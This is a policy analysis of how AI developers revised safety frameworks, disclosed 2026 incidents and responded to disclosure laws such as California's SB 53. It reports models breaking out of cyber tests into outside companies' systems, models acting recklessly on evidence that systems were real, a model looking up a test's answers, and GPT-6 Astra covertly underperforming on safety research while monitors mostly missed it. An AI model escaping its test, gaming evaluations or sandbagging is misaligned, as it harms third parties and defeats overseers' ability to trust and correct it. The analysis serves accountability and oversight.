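OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The company added categories for models that could copy themselves or hide their capabilities, and stopped specifically testing how persuasive its models are, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). It also reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. Fortune (2025) reported that this clause was among the changes that drew criticism.

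OpenAI says that before using the clause it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The requirement to announce the adjustment is valuable because outsiders would know when OpenAI had used the clause. But OpenAI would make all the judgements itself, including whether a rival's safeguards were comparable.

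A reasonable argument for such a clause is that a careful developer may prevent little harm by withholding a dangerous capability that a careless one already offers. But one company's lower standard can then justify another's. Google DeepMind adopted a similar idea in September 2025, when it began allowing deployment decisions to depend partly on how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models.

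Anthropic went furthest in revising its commitments because it had promised the most. In 2023 it committed to pause training or delay deployment whenever its models' capabilities outpaced its safety measures. The October 2024 version weakened this commitment, saying that if Anthropic could not immediately put the required safeguards in place, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk" until it could. Zhu classifies this change as silent. In its changelog, Anthropic said it was keeping its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

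Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) removed the company's remaining promises to pause regardless of what other developers did, this time openly. It attributes the change to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

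Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also makes three promises that depend on its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its highly capable model | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
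| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The second promise is what a developer in an assurance game would offer, since it commits Anthropic to being careful if everyone else is. But a single careless competitor releases Anthropic from it, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. Such promises make disclosure more important, because they can only work if rivals disclose a good deal about their own models and safeguards.

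Version 3.0 weakened Anthropic's promises about what it will do, but it also promised more disclosure. Anthropic said it would publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. It also said it would publish a roadmap of safety goals and publicly grade its progress on them. It calls these goals public targets and "not hard commitments". A similar trade may appeal to other developers, because publishing a report costs far less than pausing development.

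### Whether competition explains the changes

Both companies cite competitors as their reason, but a company's stated reason is weak evidence of its real one. Blaming rivals makes a company look better than admitting that a promise had become a burden. It also supports the case for regulating everyone, which Anthropic favours. When Anthropic published version 3.0, it wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it was acting on a prediction about competition.

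Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the changes at Anthropic, as saying that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Finding that the systems had those capabilities could have forced a very costly slowdown while competitors kept building. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. Still, his account shows how a strict promise can make disclosure less reliable, because the company that would have to pause also interprets the tests.

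OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is evidence against a purely competitive explanation. In August it paused two weeks of training intended for deployment and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). One of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had found signs that another, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was its first model to reach that level and needed stronger safeguards.

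OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework that August. The changes could make the rules stricter, since OpenAI was adding monitoring and security at the time, but OpenAI was making them as its models approached the framework's highest levels, where the rules matter most.

Competition therefore does not always outweigh safety commitments, at least after an alarming incident. It seems to have the most effect on promises about future dangers, where developers can easily imagine what they would lose by keeping the promise and the harm is still hypothetical. Competition probably explains few of the smaller changes in Zhu's data, many of which concern testing methods or internal procedures.

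### The case for revising early promises

Developers wrote their first frameworks before anyone had much experience testing for these dangers. Anthropic (2026) says its thresholds proved far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, and the results were still unclear. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

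Developers seem to have loosened some rules because of what they learned from applying them. In 2024, Anthropic moved from comprehensive testing every three months to every six, because the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often instead of thoroughly. Zhu's method counts less frequent testing as a weakening, although it could make people safer. If the first commitments were too detailed or too ambitious, sensible corrections would mostly loosen them, so the 75% figure alone doesn't show whether developers were learning from experience or backing away from their commitments.

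Some promises may also have been impossible for one company to keep. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. Anthropic had hoped governments would be ready to act by the time models became dangerous enough to need such security, but says governments have moved slowly.

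GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it will not follow. GovAI also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without offering anything adequate in return. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is more critical and sees the revision as a matter of whether people can trust Anthropic's future promises.

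The timing of a revision can help in judging it. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, and it says the policy led it to develop better ways of blocking dangerous requests. That is a success for a voluntary promise. But in the same month, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who might steal a model. It explained that the relevant dangers came mainly from many people using an unguarded model, and that few employees could steal one. The reasoning is plausible, but an outsider can't easily tell whether Anthropic would have reached the same conclusion if the original standard had been easy to meet.

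The promise to pause is harder to assess because Anthropic withdrew it before reaching the higher capability levels where it expected the safeguards to become unmanageable. Withdrawing it early was more honest than keeping it until a model crossed the threshold and then abandoning it, which would have been an obvious breach. But the early withdrawal also means nobody will find out whether Anthropic would have paused against its own interests.

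Unclear wording can weaken a commitment without any revision. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity. Critics said this rating required safeguards to stop the model from acting against its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that its commitment's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods. Gallagher points out that OpenAI had no reliable way to test for that ability, and that no independent body could settle the dispute before the launch. This is decomposition in Chafetz and Pozen's sense, and Zhu's method cannot detect it because the text stays the same.

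A developer that revises a promise as it learns should be able to explain what it learned, list every change, and propose a replacement that serves the same purpose. Anthropic explained at length what it had learned when it released version 3.0 of its safety policy, but it did not list every change. For example, it never mentioned dropping its promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Its critics and defenders disagree mainly about whether its new reports and conditional promises can replace a pause.

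### The proposal for agreed limits

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed limits that developers would accept together, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits that use perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 5 is, on average, as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing among five equally likely options.

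On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, called for limits on how capable AI can become relative to people. Developers could relax these limits as safety methods improve, but would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind. OpenAI said that its September pause in work on its most capable models had come "at a real competitive cost".

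Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The White House commitments of 2023 also named nobody to check on progress, but the omission is more serious for an agreed limit. A developer that ignored the limit could gain a large lead over those that respected it, and outsiders might not find out until the developer released the model.

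Anthropic replied within a week, on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) offered to work on shared measures and published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, from which perplexity is calculated. Developers rarely release such figures, so the exchange is a small example of one company's disclosure prompting another's.

Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool but has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It is measured after the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text, so it does not capture the effects of the reinforcement learning that follows. A developer could stay within the limit and still make its model much more capable in the second stage, so a limit on loss alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Loss figures from two companies are also comparable only if both test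 their models on the same text.

An agreement between developers would therefore need several measures and someone with access to check them. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. If its competitors did the same, each company could have some assurance that the others were keeping to a limit. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed principles for legislation that include such evaluators and a limit on how fast AI systems improve themselves.

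## Voluntary disclosure of AI incidents in 2026

In the summer of 2026, several developers had to decide whether to tell the public about incidents that had already happened, rather than the possible future dangers that safety frameworks mostly cover. Such decisions test a disclosure norm harder than a routine system card does. In most of these cases, a developer or an outside tester was measuring a model's hacking ability when the model acted against real systems outside the test.

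Developers apparently had no legal duty to publish any of this. California said even OpenAI's case fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

### Who disclosed what

The first public notice came from a victim, Hugging Face. Its *Security incident disclosure*, published on July 16, 2026, described a break-in by an autonomous AI agent. The company did not know which model the agent used and had reported the break-in to law enforcement.

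Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), the company's security monitoring raised an alert on July 19 and its staff connected it to Hugging Face on July 20, so OpenAI disclosed its role about a day after learning of it. But one of its teams had seen warning signs in late May, and the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise how significant those signs were.

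OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, covers 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models gained access to the systems of three organisations. The two organisations Anthropic had reached had not noticed the access, and it was still trying to contact the third.

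On August 4 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of one of its own tests (*Incident Report*, 2026). In a statement the same day, OpenAI (2026) said that two of the actions involved its model and the rest involved "another lab". OpenAI did not name the other lab, but AISI attributed the remaining 17 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic discussed the case on August 31 in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

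Meta's and Google's incidents came out through the press. *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) relied on unnamed people who knew about the matter. Meta then confirmed the story and promised "a full retrospective once we have all the facts" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*). In September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google's Gemini had got into three companies' websites in May.

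| Made public | Developer | How the incident came out |
|---|---|---|
| July 20 | OpenAI | OpenAI described a model that had escaped its test environment |
| July 21 | OpenAI | OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in |
| July 30 | Anthropic | Anthropic searched its records and published three incidents |
| August 4 | Anthropic, OpenAI | AISI reported on its own test |
| August 4 | OpenAI | OpenAI published an incident that an outside tester had found |
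| Early August | Meta | Journalists reported it and Meta confirmed it |
| By August 8 | Moonshot AI | A US testing firm reported that the model had looked up a test's answers |
| September 9 | Anthropic | Anthropic published a fourth incident, which its first search had missed |
| September 18 | Google | Journalists reported it and Google confirmed it |

### How voluntary the disclosures were

OpenAI's announcement of July 21 is weaker evidence of openness than it looks. Hugging Face had already published its notice, hired forensic specialists and contacted law enforcement, so OpenAI had reason to expect that someone would trace the break-in. If OpenAI had stayed silent, it would also have been hiding the source of the break-in from Hugging Face, which was still investigating.

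Anthropic had more freedom to say nothing, because the organisations it reached had not detected anything and it found the incidents only because it looked for them. Its decision to disclose them is some of the best evidence that one company's disclosure can lead to another's without a law.

Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all got into outsiders' systems during tests run by the outside tester Irregular. Irregular described Meta's case as the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Google's case involved the same problem, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). The four developers therefore faced a similar decision about whether to disclose. Anthropic published after its own search, and OpenAI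 published six days after Irregular told it. Meta and Google confirmed their cases only once reporters had the story.

Meta may have been planning to publish when its investigation finished, but Google had decided not to. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), Google told the *Journal* that it had not disclosed the incidents because it did not consider them an example of "misalignment", meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, said the model had stopped in all three cases and "acted appropriately".

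But in July Anthropic had also thought that its incidents were mainly operational failures, and it published them anyway. The White House commitment on public reporting covers new releases, so Google could decide which accidents to disclose. Google's explanation resembles its earlier argument that a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet need a full report.

### What silence means

In July, KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* warned that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and Chinese developers did not necessarily mean they had had no incidents. Meta and Google soon turned out to have had them. Before Google's became known, people could easily mistake the company's silence for a clean record. On August 6, the software developer Simon Willison joked that Gemini "really needs to catch up on accidentally cyberattacking other companies"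 (Willison (2026)), although it had already done so in May.

An outsider may learn little from a developer's silence. Suppose six of ten developers have had an incident, and three of those six disclose it. Three of the seven silent developers are then hiding an incident, so an outsider who started with a 60% suspicion of each developer should lower it to 43% for a silent one. If only one of the six discloses, five of the nine silent developers are hiding an incident, and the suspicion falls only to 56%.

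A developer's silence is weak evidence that it has had no incidents. Outsiders can't tell how weak, because they don't know how often developers disclose the incidents they have. *The Courtesy Regime*, an essay about the summer's disclosures, calls silence "evidence of nothing at all", but that would be true only if developers with incidents never disclosed them.

Some developers that have disclosed no incidents may not know they had any. Anthropic did not know about its own until it began searching on July 23, and that search was incomplete. In September, Anthropic (2026) disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which it had found while collecting records for METR to review. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as severe. In Dye's model, managers with bad news can hide among those who have no news, and AI developers with bad news can also hide among those that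 never looked for incidents.

A developer could distinguish itself from others by publishing how many records it searched, how it searched them and what it found, even if it found nothing. Anthropic's July report included most of this information and encouraged other developers to carry out similar reviews. Journalists and customers could ask each developer for the same information. A company can easily avoid a subject nobody has raised, but once asked, reporters can publish its refusal to answer, and a false denial is risky when a testing firm or a victim may know the truth.

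### What disclosure cost

The developers that came forward faced heavy criticism. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described "fierce criticism" of AI firms' security and calls for regulation from both parties. A group of Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents about the Hugging Face break-in, a request that can precede an investigation or lawsuit. Patrick Moorhead, a technology analyst, told Osmonbekov that trust in the leading models had eroded and that companies now gave security more weight when choosing suppliers. In December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers that had disclosed the most.

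OpenAI's more detailed disclosure gave critics more to question. On August 26 OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face incident, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent one. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, promised readers an account of what OpenAI still had not disclosed. Fortune (2026) reported that critics also asked why the outside investigators had only six days at OpenAI's offices and why OpenAI had limited them to the attack on Hugging Face. These questions were reasonable, but Google had disclosed too little in August for anyone to ask it similar ones.

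Disclosure also earned OpenAI some goodwill. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation. Anthropic commended OpenAI for publishing.

Developers that waited for journalists were also criticized. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) about Meta's incident called for federal testing standards and disclosure obligations. Google drew headlines about its secrecy as well as its model. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) accused it of keeping quiet for months, but that count starts in May, when Google may not yet have known about the incidents.

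Much of the anger was about the incidents themselves, so it would probably have followed however the news came out. A developer deciding whether to disclose must weigh the damage from disclosing against the risk of exposure. Suppose disclosure does 10 points of damage and exposure by someone else does 20, because the company then looks secretive as well as careless. Silence does less harm on average whenever the chance of exposure is below 50%. That chance was unusually high in the summer of 2026, since Irregular worked for several developers and reporters were looking for more cases. In a quieter year, a developer whose victims had noticed nothing might stay silent.

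### How far to trust the first account

A developer that volunteers an incident also gets to explain it first. In July Anthropic said its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models had mistakenly believed that everything they reached was part of a simulation. It also listed differences between its case and OpenAI's, most of them favourable to Anthropic. Robinson (2026) repeated the operational explanation in an August overview for lawyers and security staff.

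Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation in September. It had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, and closer study showed that the models had ignored strong evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic now described this behavior as biased reasoning and recklessness, which it considered forms of misalignment. It blamed the earlier mistake partly on its wish to publish quickly.

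The correction made Anthropic look worse, which counts in its favour. Anthropic also had a practical reason to make it, because METR was about to examine the same records and could have reached the same conclusion itself. The agreement gives METR eight weeks, with an option to extend, and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with METR. METR had much less time at OpenAI, although its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

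### Whether the disclosures were advertisements

Some critics saw the disclosures as marketing. They could point to OpenAI's July statement, which referred to "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and "an even more capable pre-release model", and encouraged security teams to apply for access to its models. *The Courtesy Regime* largely agrees with the critics, arguing that developers who can choose what to publish will favour failures that make their models look powerful over those that show ordinary carelessness.

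The evidence only partly supports the view that these disclosures were advertising. Anthropic's July report was mostly about carelessness. The models had used basic methods, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed that the test machines were connected to the internet. OpenAI's later account included the warning signs the company had missed in May, which an advertisement would have left out.

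OpenAI's report of November 2026, *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, is even harder to explain as marketing. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did worse work on safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities research. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this, and the company did not find the exact cause. Customers would have struggled to discover the problem themselves, and learning of it could make them doubt the model's other work.

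Even that report may improve OpenAI's reputation for honesty, so nobody can rule out self-interest. But a self-interested disclosure can still be true, and Hugging Face had independently documented the break-in. Self-interest is a bigger problem for estimating how common incidents are or what a typical one looks like, because the published cases may be unrepresentative. A rule that specified which incidents to report would reduce this problem whatever the developers' motives.

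### Poor reports and missing ones

Critics arguably should not treat a poor system card more harshly than a missing one. They can check a detailed card's claims and quote its mistakes, but if a developer publishes no card, they can only object to its absence. If a weak card attracts more hostility than no card, developers learn to publish nothing, and the more open companies suffer most.

Suppose producing a full card is a burden of 10 points for a developer and producing a thin one is a burden of 2. If criticism adds 9 points for a thin card but only 5 for a missing one, the developer's burden is lowest if it publishes nothing. If criticism adds 12 points for a missing card but only 3 for a thin one, the developer will publish the thin card, for a total burden of 5. The full card is the least burdensome option only if criticism adds more than 8 points for a thin card and more than 10 for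 a missing one.

The argument is right about the order, but it does not justify criticizing poor model cards less harshly. If critics had welcomed Google's thin first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro just for existing, the company would have had little reason to publish a longer report. Critics could also routinely ask about competitors. A reviewer who finds a badly designed test in one developer's card can ask whether its rivals ran that test at all, and publish their answers or their refusal to answer.

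## What AI disclosure laws require and what they have changed

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish much of what they had been publishing voluntarily. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect later, and the European Union has been able to enforce its rules since August 2026. In the first year of California's law, OpenAI has been publicly accused of breaking it and has also asked for it to be made stricter.

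### What SB 53 requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A company that trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Most of the law's duties apply only to large developers, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates there are about five to eight.

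| Duty | Deadline | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Review it at least once a year | The public |
| Publish and justify any material change to the framework | Within 30 days | The public |
| Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model | At or before release | The public |
| Summarise assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | California's Office of Emergency Services |
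| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovering it | The same office |
| Report an incident that could soon kill or seriously injure someone | Within 24 hours | Police or another suitable authority |

Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card with this information meets the publication requirement. Developers may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

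Only the state's attorney general can sue over a breach, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The clause on fines names only large developers, so a smaller developer that ignored its duties would apparently face no fine. Even for a company with revenue just above $500 million, the maximum fine per violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue. A late amendment cut the maximum from $10 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, and another moved risk assessments of internal models out of public view. An earlier California State Assembly analysis describes a draft that would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but the final law has no such requirement.

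SB 53 also protects employees who manage severe risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. These protections could matter more than the fines, because these employees often know what a system card leaves out.

### How the law turns a norm into a duty

In SB 53's opening findings, legislators observed that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry practice, but that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. The law therefore requires little of the leading companies that they had not already promised to do, and its main effect on them is that they are no longer free to stop.

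SB 53 also closes some of the gaps that developers used in 2025. Google defended its late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro by calling the model a preview. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available for others to use, unless the sharing is mainly for development or evaluation. A public preview would almost certainly count, so the report would be due immediately.

OpenAI's argument that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model would also be harder to make, because the law defines frontier models by a fixed amount of computing power, not by comparison with the newest models. But outsiders often cannot check how much computing power went into a model. Developers also decide when a modified model has changed enough to need a new report, using criteria they set in their own frameworks.

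The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer defines dangerous capabilities, protects its model weights, uses outside assessors and responds to incidents. SB 53 requires the developer only to describe its approach to each one. The law does not set a maximum acceptable level of risk or name a test that every developer must run.

Once a developer has written its framework, however, breaking it is a violation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the idea as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving the government some power to check them. This avoids technical rules that might soon be out of date, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less, since a vague commitment creates much less legal risk than a precise one.

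### How the other laws differ

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE) began as a stricter bill. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on condition that legislators amend it, and most of the amendments brought it closer to California's law. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act adds a compulsory audit. The EU's AI Act sets the legal duties, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to meet them.

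| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Safety framework | Public | Public | Public | Goes to the European Commission under the Code |
| Report on a new model | Public, at or before release | Public, before release | Public, at or before release | Goes to the Commission under the Code |
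| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes, with a public summary | No, but the Code usually expects outside testing |
| Main authority | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new state office | Attorney general and the state's emergency agency | European Commission |

The EU's approach is closer to a confidential tax filing than to a public release. The Code expects developers to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only where that would help reduce risk. Regulators may learn more this way, because developers do not have to withhold details that would be dangerous to publish, but journalists and customers learn less.

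New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they know enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. California gives them 15 days, and the EU's Code sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says that New York's new office, part of the Department of Financial Services, can write further reporting rules. New York could therefore fix some gaps without passing another law, whereas California's legislature would have to amend SB 53.

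New York's maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The original bill allowed $10 million and $30 million, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The EU can fine a developer 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in August 2026. For a developer with €10 billion in turnover, that would be €300 million.

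New York's legislature had also passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiations in which the industry had a lot of influence, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Illinois kept its audit requirement. Auditors there will need expertise in frontier model safety and must have no financial conflicts. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, they will assess a developer's internal controls and whether it substantially complies with the law, and the developer will have to post a summary and a redacted report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says this duty starts on January 1, 2028, so nobody has seen an audit under it yet.

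### Why the July 2026 incidents fell outside SB 53

The law has four definitions of a critical safety incident, and California said that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the threshold for reporting:

| Definition | How it applies to the Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, causing death or injury | No. The models entered another company's systems, and nobody was hurt |
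| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | No. OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable |

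The fourth definition comes closest to fitting because it does not require anyone to be hurt. It excludes tests designed to produce deception, but OpenAI was testing hacking ability, so that exclusion might not have applied. Whether the definition applied would depend on whether the models had deceived OpenAI or had merely escaped, and on whether their behaviour showed that a catastrophe had become more likely. A regulator could have read the definition more broadly, but a developer could also have reasonably concluded that it did not have to report.

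Reporting the break-in under SB 53 would not have made it public either. The law exempts incident reports from California's Public Records Act, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymous, combined information, starting in January 2027. The voluntary disclosures of July and August gave the public far more information than the law would have required, even if the incident had qualified.

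Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his earlier and broader bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. New York's definitions are nearly the same as California's, so RAISE would probably not have covered the break-in either, even if it had been in force. The EU's Code fits the break-in much better because it has a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. But the AI Act's wording on serious incidents was designed for finished AI systems, and how it applies to the models behind them is unclear. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues for reading that wording broadly enough to serve its purpose.

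### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but on August 21 it asked California to strengthen the law. It wanted the law "amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI was the first major developer to ask for a stronger law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). It wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. The new rule would cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

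The new definition of an incident would probably matter more than the extension to unreleased models. SB 53 already requires incident reports for any frontier model, released or not, and the state's reporting form must include a question about whether an incident involved internal use. The July break-in fell outside that requirement mainly because it did too little physical or financial damage.

OpenAI may have changed its position out of self-interest. It had already faced the consequences of disclosing its own incident, so a rule that made competitors disclose theirs would hurt it relatively little. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma would also want such a rule. The proposal could still be a good one, since it would have covered the cases that Meta and Google did not disclose until reporters had the story.

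In November, Ziosi and colleagues still listed serious-incident reporting among the things California needed to improve. Some of them have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in the law, including Anthropic and California's Office of Emergency Services, but the gap is easy to see in the law's text.

### The allegation against OpenAI

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that the dispute concerns the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May to meet the law's requirements. In the framework, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control)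 and then give the model a tier from one to three for each.

OpenAI's system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September contained no such tiers. OpenAI assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework instead. The Midas Project points out that this framework has no category for loss of control, the danger that the July break-in had just made prominent.

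OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied. It said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices fit specific legal requirements. If the newer document only describes existing practice, OpenAI could argue that its published assessments were enough, but that is hard to reconcile with a promise to assign tiers. OpenAI may also have assigned tiers without publishing them, which would raise the question of whether its release reports left out results the law requires.

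Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told *Fortune* that it was "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". That makes the allegation unusually easy to check, because it depends only on whether OpenAI did what its own document promised, not on whether Astra was safe. Before SB 53, the same omission would have led to another dispute over a promise, like the one over Google's late model card, and nobody could have ruled on it.

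If the attorney general won a case and each release counted as one violation, the fines could reach $3 million. Counting each missing tier separately would make 12 violations and raise the maximum to $12 million. By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the attorney general had brought a case. Developers would learn how seriously to take their own frameworks from a ruling or settlement, or from a long period with no public enforcement.

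The case also shows that developers have an incentive to promise less. OpenAI is open to complaint because it committed to four specific risks and three tiers. A developer that had promised only to "consider relevant risks" could have published the same system cards without giving anyone grounds to complain.

### Enforcement in Europe

*EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that the European Commission started by sending information requests about safety, security and copyright to more than 30 AI companies. It sent them on September 1, 2026, a month after its enforcement powers began. Requests this broad can reach companies that disclose nothing voluntarily.

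The Commission seems likely to focus next on the companies that volunteered the most information. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both had disclosed break-ins by their models during tests. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests.

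The Commission can hardly ignore a break-in just because the company responsible reported it. But if only companies that report break-ins face investigations, others will learn to keep quiet. A general duty to report would reduce this problem, because failing to report would itself be a violation. Regulators could also impose smaller penalties on companies that report promptly.

### What a justification leaves out

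SB 53 requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and "a justification for that modification". It does not require the developer to list the changes, publish a marked copy or keep the old version online. A developer that made 20 changes could publish a thoughtful justification of the most important one without telling readers about the other 19.

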